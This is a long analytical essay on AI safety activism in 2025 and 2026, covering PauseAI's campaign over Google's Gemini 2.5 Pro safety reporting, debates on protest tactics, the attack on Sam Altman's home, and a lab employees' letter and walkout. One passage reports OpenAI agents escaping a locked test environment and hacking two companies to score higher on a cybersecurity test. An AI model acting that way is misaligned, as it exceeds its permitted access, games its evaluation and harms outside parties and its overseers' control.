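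On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again in 2024 under a G7 code of conduct. Google did not answer when reporters asked whether the British or American safety institutes had tested the model (Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025)). A senior Google manager said there was no report because the release was "experimental", although the company had just opened the model to all its free users.

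Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. One governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In a 17-page update on 28 April, Google mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

All of this was public before PauseAI started campaigning. PauseAI arranged the facts by date in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It accused Google of breaking the spirit of paragraph I, because the first report came late and mentioned no outside testing, and of explicitly breaking paragraph VIII, because the company would not say whether governments had taken part.

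Some AI safety researchers thought Google had not clearly broken its commitments. The commitments set no deadline for publishing, and Google could say it would explain in due course. They also define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States, so paragraph I did not plainly require it to send a model to the British institute first. But the charge under paragraph VIII seems fair, because a promise to explain who tests a model is worth little if the company can refuse to answer a direct question about it.

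On 30 June PauseAI gathered outside DeepMind's London office for what it called its biggest protest yet. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) gives the slogan as "Stick to your commitments" and states that the group's ultimate goal is a moratorium. Volunteers then emailed their representatives to ask them to sign an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which PauseAI published on 29 August.

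PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories, though the press reported 60. They included former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, the Bishop of Oxford, and politicians from more than ten parties. Only 14 were members of the House of Commons, and 22 sat in the House of Lords. The other 27 belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have little power over AI companies. No UK government minister signed.

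| What the letter asked of Google | What Google had offered by the day of publication |
|---|---|
| Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it | No new definition |
| Publish a timetable for future safety reports | No timetable |
| Say which governments and outside bodies test each model, and when | Named four testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said that one had received it after the release |

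Google DeepMind said it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after 25 March. It said it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis too. Google had not answered the same question from the press in April. It probably answered this time because of the letter and TIME's exclusive report on it, since it now faced an accusation from politicians as well as a query from a reporter.

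The answer was a small gain but also strengthened the complaint, because a government body that receives a model after the public does cannot warn anyone before the release.

The researchers who disliked the campaign also objected that other companies were worse. Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. Miller replied that PauseAI had chosen Google because DeepMind was in London. Critics also argued that a deadline on release day would make safety staff rush their tests, and that a model might be most dangerous while only the company was using it. These objections are reasons to want a better rule, but they do not excuse a company from following one it had accepted.

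The campaign brought a demand from the technical safety agenda to politicians who may have been unfamiliar with model cards. PauseAI acted as a moderate group in this case, so it is not evidence of a radical flank effect. The campaign did not lead to a law. Peter Kyle, technology secretary at the time, had said before the 2024 election that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had delayed its AI bill, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

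### The insiders' case against a movement

A few days after the letter appeared, the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, cited the DeepMind campaign as a sign of a trend that would do more harm than good. His strongest argument is about reputation. Few people outside the field know what AI safety researchers propose, so a visible protest will shape most people's first impression of them. Opponents will then associate the protesters' worst moments with every expert who shares their concern. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates when the public sees them as clearly separate, but he doubts this could happen in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both.

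Some evidence suggests that insiders share this fear. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public outreach. It soon parted with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. Others object even to lawful activism. They agree with PauseAI about the danger, but think that placards and chants remind people of activists who throw soup at paintings or block roads, and that people therefore resent PauseAI for tactics it hasn't used.

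Moderates can separate themselves from radicals, as PauseAI has by forbidding illegal acts and condemning threats. The Austrian experiment on distancing suggests that this helps, and the experiments on protesting scientists found little or no loss of public trust. These findings don't fully address Leicht's concern, which is about officials, especially those looking for a reason to dismiss the experts. He reported that senior members of the Trump administration were already tracking the money behind AI safety groups and readily dismissing advice they could link to the field's main donors.

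Leicht's second argument is about authenticity. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop American states from regulating AI, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht attributes this to opposition that politicians believed was genuine, channelled by figures such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. PauseAI had also campaigned, but its contribution was tiny by comparison. He argues that the proposal's supporters could have called the opposition manufactured if safety donors had visibly organised it.

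The vote supports each side only in part. Public pressure rather than expert advice protected the states' power to pass safety laws, which is roughly how PauseAI says politics works. But the pressure came without a safety movement, which supports Leicht. Leicht's argument also proves too much. If concern loses its value as soon as anyone organises it, no campaign could ever help, yet politicians plainly do respond to trade unions and churches with well-known organisers.

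His third argument is that a movement cannot change its demands quickly enough. Experts revise their proposals as the technology changes, while supporters join for a simple demand and may see a revision as betrayal. Leicht gives the example of a movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training. Either demand would have been unworkable two years later. A movement that needs many supporters will also attract people with other grievances, such as lost jobs or data centres' use of water, and they may come to lead it.

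PauseAI's experience partly supports this. One of its organisers in Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other complaints. To guard against capture, PauseAI requires national chapters to accept its core positions, and the central organisation can withdraw the right to use its name. Its supporters add that people will organise around AI whether or not safety advocates take part, so staying away would leave the movement to others. That seems right, and it is the best reply to the argument about capture, but it does less to answer the worry about outdated demands.

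Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, defends working as a moderate for a different reason. He looks for relatively cheap measures that AI companies might adopt, so he has to persuade people who know the subject well and will spot mistakes. A moderate also has to learn how each company works and which managers might agree. He thinks radicals can do without those details and often come to see the companies as faceless villains. On this view, moderates have the advantage of knowing more, which does not depend on what officials think of protesters.

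A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning replied that the DeepMind campaign was based on the exact wording of the commitments, and that its organisers had considered how DeepMind's staff would feel. The volunteer conceded one drawback, the difficulty of getting people at frontier labs into a real conversation. People who try to influence the labs from inside depend on such conversations, but their need for a company's goodwill will also make it harder for them to conclude that the company should stop.

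### The case for public pressure

That drawback is central to the argument for protest. Elmore tells people who join AI companies that doing so is morally wrong, especially if they believe the companies might destroy humanity. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental campaigning, said that the climate movement had learned decades ago not to trust industry, while some people in AI safety still divided the labs into "good guys" and "bad guys". Safety teams may also serve as "safetywashing", letting a company point to its researchers while it builds more powerful systems as fast as before.

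Researchers inside the labs answer that somebody has to work out how to make the systems safe, and that the labs have the most capable models. Some of the people Elmore has criticised by name add that personal attacks make it hard for them to work with PauseAI US. Offending experts is riskier for a protest group than offending a company, because the group relies on the experts' research when it talks to politicians.

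PauseAI's more persuasive argument is about incentives. A legislator can be convinced by an excellent briefing and still do nothing, because no voters are asking for action and an industry is asking for the opposite. By PauseAI's account, a member of the European Parliament told the group in February 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. On this view, experts supply the proposal and the movement makes it politically safe to adopt. Similarly, the American task force women got a compromise from Carter's campaign in 1976 because they had a noisy caucus behind them.

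Social Change Lab argued more broadly that social movements suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably, and that they could press companies and governments to act with the caution the public wants. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72 percent of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report, wanted a mixture of groups and tactics, as in the climate movement. She acknowledged that violence could "bring the whole movement down". She also thought that some experts underestimated the public's ability to follow complicated subjects.

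Rogers also pointed out that the climate movement had an agreed goal. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and people who fear extinction share an opponent but want different laws. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups might help pass particular laws, but it is less clear who would ask for rules that matter only to AI safety, such as tests for a model that might escape human control.

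### What Europe's campaign against modified crops can teach

Supporters of AI protest often look for a precedent in which campaigners stopped a profitable technology before it caused a disaster. Miller has cited the British abolitionists, who combined a parliamentary campaign with mass support. But they took twenty years to end the slave trade and three more decades to end slavery, which is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops looks like a closer match because it won quickly.

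In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was, and before 1990 there were practically no European rules on it. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and others pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and by the spring of 1999 the major chains had done so. That June a group of governments refused to approve any new GM crop, which stopped approvals for about three years. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

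Part of the GM food case carries over to AI. Public opinion on GM food moved within three years, although the food had not harmed anyone. Small protests were enough to attract the press, as they were in May 2023, when a handful of people demonstrated against Altman at University College London and newspapers around the world reported it. Shocks also helped, even without a logical connection to the technology. The outbreak of mad cow disease in 1996 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, both made Europeans more suspicious of what scientists were doing to food. A movement that is already organised can use such shocks, but they also make it difficult to say how much of the change the protesters caused.

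The political advantages of the campaign against GM crops are harder to reproduce. European governments could block approvals jointly or ban a crop alone, so activists needed to win over only a few countries, and Green parties were in government in several of them. Supermarkets could replace GM ingredients at little cost, and customers barely noticed. AI companies are mostly American, their users would notice if products were withdrawn, and no governing party in the United States or Britain supported a pause between 2023 and 2025. The optimistic case also relied on the AI industry appearing, in 2023, to spend less on politics than biotechnology companies had, which was more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Two years later, Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million.

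Europe's GM moratorium also applied only in Europe. That was enough for people who did not want to eat GM food or live near the fields, but a Europe-only pause on AI would not be enough for people who fear that an AI system could kill everyone, since a model trained in California or Beijing would threaten Europeans just as much. A pause would have to include the countries where the leading companies are, and those countries see themselves as competing over AI in a way that no country did over soya beans.

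The anti-GM movement's tactics are also a poor guide for AI protesters. Activists destroyed GM crops in test fields, often secretly, and forced researchers to pay for guards. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because of the vandalism. But anti-GM campaigners had few allies to lose inside Monsanto, the leading seed company, while AI protesters have many potential allies inside the labs, including people who could refuse to work on a dangerous system or tell the public about one.

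Most plant scientists disagreed with the campaign against GM crops. They considered the approved crops safe, and many still think Europe's rules were a mistake. The campaign is therefore good evidence that protest can restrict a technology, but not that it can get safety experts' proposals considered. An AI movement that copied it might win restrictions without getting any models tested.

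## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

In September 2025, Anton Leicht warned that opponents would associate every AI safety expert with the protesters' worst moments. In April 2026, someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The accused had posted on the public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI but belonged to neither group. Within days, commentators, an OpenAI executive and a White House adviser blamed the attack, more or less directly, on the belief that AI could wipe out humanity. Many AI researchers hold that belief, and the heads of the leading labs have expressed it.

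### The case

Federal prosecutors allege that the accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, attacked the house on 10 April 2026, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he was carrying a document that argued against AI, called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and asked others to join him. Court filings quote him warning of "impending extinction".

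The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. State prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) gives the possible state sentence as 19 years to life. The accused pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

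His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes his actions to a mental health crisis, says he had no desire to harm anyone, and has called the case a property crime at best. At a bail hearing later in May, which Courthouse News described in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, Ward said that the accused had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor replied that the accused had planned for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that the accused might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

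In June the police were still investigating whether a second person had helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial, so no court had yet tested the allegations. Ward said that day that the accused had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was receiving treatment. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, but the defence was not pursuing it for the time being.

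The two sides' accounts lead to different views of the movement. If the prosecutors are right, the accused acted on a political belief, and it is reasonable to ask where he got it. If the defence is right, the belief may have affected little more than his choice of target. Both accounts could be partly true. Even his own lawyer, Ward, connected him with the cause, though in his favour, telling reporters that his client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI.

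### Thirty-four messages

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the suspect's link to the group. He joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in PauseAI, took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support from the group. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

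These figures come from PauseAI, which has an obvious interest in making the link look small. But it also made the unflattering disclosure that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, and stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone planning either to email a senator or to carry out an attack could have written that.

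Stop AI had even less contact with him. It said he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After someone told him it would, he stopped posting. His most explicit known remark was about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", which he said in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, as Duffy reported for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Thephrase refers to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

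Both groups therefore enforced their rules against violent talk, which kept it off their forums but could not stop the accused from holding such views elsewhere. PauseAI argues that its work makes violence less likely, because frightened people who find no peaceful way to act may end up "isolated, desperate individuals". The idea is plausible, but this case doesn't support it, because the accused had a peaceful route open to him for two years and took no part beyond posting messages. One case cannot refute the idea either, particularly if he was psychotic, and nobody can count the people who joined a march but might otherwise have turned to violence.

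Both groups condemned the attack at once. Stop AI said it had removed its two co-founders in 2025 after "provocative statements regarding violence". One of them was the man whose threats had led OpenAI to lock down its offices that November. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but that nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gave people something else to do.

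The attack's first measurable effect on PauseAI US was lost time. Its director, Holly Elmore, was flying to Washington to prepare for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a man she had never worked with. She described going back and forth between the lobbying and "being really smeared with a connection to this event".

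Some of that connection came from the press. Duffy's CNN article reported that mainstream safety groups had quickly distanced themselves from the attack, but its headline put the accused in the "underbelly of the anti-AI movement". The Austrian experiment on distancing suggests that moderates gain by disowning radicals, but its participants read the moderates' response as part of the story. Many people who saw CNN's headline would not have read as far as the safety groups' response.

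### The argument over extinction talk

Altman was among the first to look for a cause beyond the attacker. In a blog post that day, he called a recent *New Yorker* profile of him "incendiary" and reflected on the power of words. He also wrote that fear about AI was justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In its official statement, OpenAI called robust debate important to democracy and condemned violence against anyone on any side, without blaming anybody for the attack.

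Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, said that nobody should be surprised if constant warnings of extinction from prominent writers drive someone to "extreme action". Weiss-Blatt named Eliezer Yudkowsky, and also criticised Elmore for "raising the stakes about doom" while accepting that Elmore had never advocated violence. According to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

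Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He also spoke of the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers", a label for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* mentions a shooting near Altman's property two days after the attack, which OpenAI said was unrelated. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* nevertheless counts both incidents as attacks by the "followers" of a movement.

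The objection that mattered most for insiders came from Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making models reflect human values. He wrote publicly that it was bad to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and to suggest that they should not express their concerns. Wolfe later said he had a better impression of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full, and OpenAI pointed reporters to that second post. Even so, he had first felt that his own company's policy chief was using the attack against people with legitimate worries, some of which Wolfe's field exists to address.

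Platformer replied to Altman that the labs' leaders had used the same language for a decade. In 2014 Elon Musk said that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concluded that a call for calm was unconvincing from someone who had spent ten years warning of the danger. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* added that the executives' warnings had been partly a sales tactic.

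This is a strong answer to anyone who blames only the activists, but it does not rebut Weiss-Blatt's claim that apocalyptic talk can push vulnerable people towards violence. If she is right, the lab leaders share the responsibility, and their warnings may have carried more weight because they are better known.

The evidence for her claim is weak. She had read the accused's Discord posts and described a long process of radicalisation, but posts record what a person believed without showing what made him act. A great many people have heard the same warnings and hardly any have attacked anyone, so the warnings alone are not enough to cause violence, though they could still slightly raise a tiny risk.

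Violence also came from a dispute that was apparently not about extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had just been approved in Gibson's district.

Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter *NonZero*, thinks that people are not morally responsible for crimes their words unintentionally inspire, but that it is still useful to ask which kinds of speech make violence more likely. He saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than another possible cause, the perception that rich people were blocking any political response. His example was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has given $50 million to Leading the Future, the pro-AI campaign network. Wright acknowledged that he, like everyone else, was speculating about what went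 on in the accused's mind.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, made a similar argument from history. The Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. Lubrano thought ignoring such concerns could feed resentment, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause.

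Leicht's prediction came partly true, since opponents did use the attack against a whole field within days. But he had expected the damage to come through a visible protest movement. Krishnan blamed a book, and could have written the same post if PauseAI had never existed. In the experiments by Simpson and Dasch, a named group committed the violence, and moderates could benefit by being a different group. Here the accused and the experts shared the belief that extinction is a real risk. A safety researcher who holds that belief can easily disown the accused, but to distance himself from the belief he would have to stop expressing it, and some of the case for testing AI models depends on it.

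### How the labs responded

Companies rarely describe how they protect their executives, so it is hard to tell how much security grew after April. OpenAI had already been encouraging staff to remove their badges before leaving the office. In July, Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to real incidents.

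The most contested response became public on 9 September. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) introduced an investigation for *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, that drew on Anthropic's job advertisements and interviews with its senior security officials. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic was watching for activists near its executives, tracking protests near its buildings, and trying to predict incidents, and in some cases it reported people to the police before any crime had occurred.

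Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) and Loupia's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* (2026) spread the story. Loupia writes that Anthropic used an outside firm that specialises in detecting risks, and that Anthropic regularly reported users to the American police if it considered them threatening.

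Anthropic did not answer the *Prospect*'s request for comment. A Turkish culture site reported that the company denies the allegations (Ulaş (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*). All of these reports are based on a single investigation, and they do not establish how much information Anthropic kept about people who had not threatened anyone.

Most people would want a company to tell the police about a person who has threatened to kill someone. PauseAI's own moderators watched for ambiguous messages, and Stop AI warned the authorities about its former leader in 2025. Monitoring lawful protests to predict crimes is harder to defend, because nearly everyone monitored will be harmless.

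Suppose that one in 10,000 activists is dangerous, and that a system correctly flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 activists, it would flag about 100 harmless people and, most of the time, the one dangerous person. These numbers are invented, but any search for people so rare will mostly flag harmless ones unless its error rate is extremely low.

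If Boguslaw's account is right, lawful groups are bearing some of the consequences of other people's violence, much as the British laws against disruptive protest restricted groups that had never blocked a road. This time a private company is acting, so no parliament debated the measure and activists have no obvious way to appeal. The measure could also discourage Anthropic researchers from meeting protesters whom the security team is watching, though nobody has reported that happening.

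The attack on Altman's home may not have caused any of this. Five months earlier, Stop AI's former leader had already given the labs a reason to watch activists, and Boguslaw connects the monitoring to Anthropic's renewed interest in national security work. Labs had also been in conflict with moderate groups before any violence. While California was considering SB 53, a bill requiring AI companies to be more open about safety, OpenAI had a sheriff's officer deliver a subpoena to the home of an advocate at a nonprofit that supported the bill. The company was investigating whether Musk was influencing its critics.

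### Effects on policy

Krishnan's post shows that the argument had reached the White House. It is weaker evidence that the attack changed anyone's mind there, since the Trump administration had already rescinded Biden's safety rules and was hostile to most new ones. Law enforcement focused more narrowly on the accused. The federal prosecutors' announcement did not mention PauseAI, Stop AI or AI safety. Craig Missakian, the United States Attorney, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

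It remains unclear whether legislators used the attack as an argument against safety bills. Krishnan, Lehane and Weiss-Blatt do not vote on legislation, and their words would matter most if they were repeated in committee hearings, floor speeches or lobbyists' letters. Opposition to a bill after April would not be enough to show that the attack had an effect, because OpenAI had lobbied against an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, and to weaken the European Union's AI Act long before the attack.

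The effect on public opinion is just as uncertain. A week after the attack, Fortune (2026) cited a recent NBC News poll in which 26 percent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. The poll measured feelings about AI, not support for regulating it. To detect an effect on that support, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about regulation shortly before and shortly after 10 April.

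Even then, another explanation would be hard to rule out. In the same week as the attack, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in decades-old software. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly questioned the heads of AI companies about the security of their models before Anthropic released Mythos, and officials urged Wall Street banks to test it. Mythos could easily have raised support for safety testing that spring, and could also have hidden a loss of support caused by the attack.

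The only direct evidence of how the attack affected access to Congress comes from Elmore. Days afterward, she was still describing PauseAI US's work on Capitol Hill with pride and did not mention any cancelled meetings. That suggests members of Congress did not immediately stop meeting with the group, but she had good reason not to publicize it if they had. McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies political movements, went further and told CNN that the movement as a whole was "gaining visibility and leverage". He based this on the history of other movements, in which radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible. The research on violent flanks is more mixed, and greater visibility does not necessarily bring influence over a bill.

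It is also unknown whether safety organisations lost money. The Future of Life Institute is the largest single funder of PauseAI's global organisation. A donor that supports both protest and policy work is exposed to the kind of association Leicht described, and might cut its grants to protesters to protect its access to officials. Or it might give more, as donors to the moderate civil rights groups did in the 1960s. American nonprofits' tax returns usually appear many months after the year ends, so their 2026 income figures will not be available for some time.

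## Lab researchers' warnings and the Freeze AI walkout, autumn 2026

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, several commentators blamed people who warned that AI could wipe out humanity. By September, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly giving that warning under their own names, and the heads of both companies were calling for slower progress. Within weeks, campaigners had gathered these statements on a web page to recruit for a national walkout. They wanted a freeze, which went well beyond what most of the employees had asked for. They also cared at least as much about jobs, electricity bills and data centres as about extinction.

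### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They added that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the pace of automated AI research. They did not specify the tools, but one would have to let rivals check on each other, since few governments would slow down if a competitor could cheat in secret.

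The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Many of the signers ran the companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Notebookcheck. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 were fighting their managers, whereas these signers wanted the government to solve a problem they shared with their managers.

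Notebookcheck reports that two nonprofits outside the labs, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter. Encode campaigns for AI laws, and one of its lawyers was the advocate who received OpenAI's subpoena at home during the fight over California's SB 53. Less than a year later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter.

The signers wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. But the headline of a CNN report published by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the request as a call for a slowdown, and the opening sentence said the signers were urging the government to slow AI development. So the press had simplified the request before any campaigner used it. The signers' careful,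 slightly vague wording had also left room for this, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the political situation might explain the wording. The Trump administration had spent two months holding back individual models with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society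 time to prepare. Collecting more than a thousand signatures across rival companies probably takes longer than a week, so the breach more likely added signers than prompted the letter.

### A week in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon also said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. The colleague was almost certainly Evan Hubinger, whose post of the same day used nearly the same words. Hubinger vouched for Coxon's account of what people at the labs believed, and also gave the personal estimate that Irreplaceable later reprinted. According to the Center for AI Safety's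 newsletter that month, Hubinger also judged current models low-risk.

OpenAI's staff were having a similar argument. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside the company, which had just released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On 10 September Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Two days later Amodei published an essay saying that the companies must slow how fast they improve their models. On 14 September Altman listed humans losing control of the future to AI as the first of two ways AI progress could go very badly.

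Gao, Pachocki and Amodei did not all want the same thing. Gao stated a fear and drew a general conclusion. Pachocki made a technical judgement about what the labs could responsibly do with existing methods. Amodei wanted slower progress but opposes a general pause, and in November he outlined legislation that stopped well short of one.

Outsiders tended to blur these differences. In a statement the same week, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that had campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare, described the company heads as calling for a "pause". The group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) reports its director, Evan Greer, as saying that nobody could "really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. Courts treat confessions in much the same way, because people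 rarely invent facts that damage them, so an admission can be believable even when the speaker is not. This reasoning is stronger for Gao, who had little to gain, than for a chief executive who might benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

### Who organised the walkout

Irreplaceable, which called the walkout, came from outside the AI safety community. KQED reported that several climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it and that it launched in August, before the September statements. It aimed to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation.

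Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* begins with anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. The group wants to build a coalition in 2027, force candidates to take a position in the 2028 election, and get a law through Congress in the first hundred days of the next presidency, with binding rules in place by January 2030. It calls its aims "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The slowdown is a larger demand than the word suggests, because it means preventing the development of AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

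The walkout's page first listed 18 partner organisations and later 22. They included the Women's March, Public Citizen, National Nurses United, and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Only a few, such as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, existed to campaign about AI.

Below its list of partners, Irreplaceable quoted Hubinger, Coxon, Amodei, Altman, Gao, and Senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders. It gave each speaker's name and job, the date, and a link to the original. Readers could therefore check the quotations, which they could not do with Roger Hallam's 2019 claim that science predicted six billion deaths.

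Turnout on 20 October seems to have been small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase. In Boston, organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard and at least five other universities to gather outside the Massachusetts State House, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). No national total is available. If each of the 50 cities and campuses had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been 1,200, about as many as had signed the employees' letter. Signing a letter is easier than missing a class, though it can carry a professional risk that joining a student rally does not.

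Lab researchers' warnings had not drawn large crowds in September either. On 17 September a few dozen people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to City Hall, where they asked officials to declare an emergency. On the way they passed a technology conference with more than 40,000 attendees. The conservative commentator Leslie Eastman thought the protesters' matching T-shirts and careful messages "smack of something other than a grassroots movement". Welborn (2026) repeated the remark on the website Hot Air, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Anton Leicht had predicted that opponents would call any organised AI movement fake. The same accusation could be made against any march that can afford matching T-shirts.

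### What the campaigners added and left out

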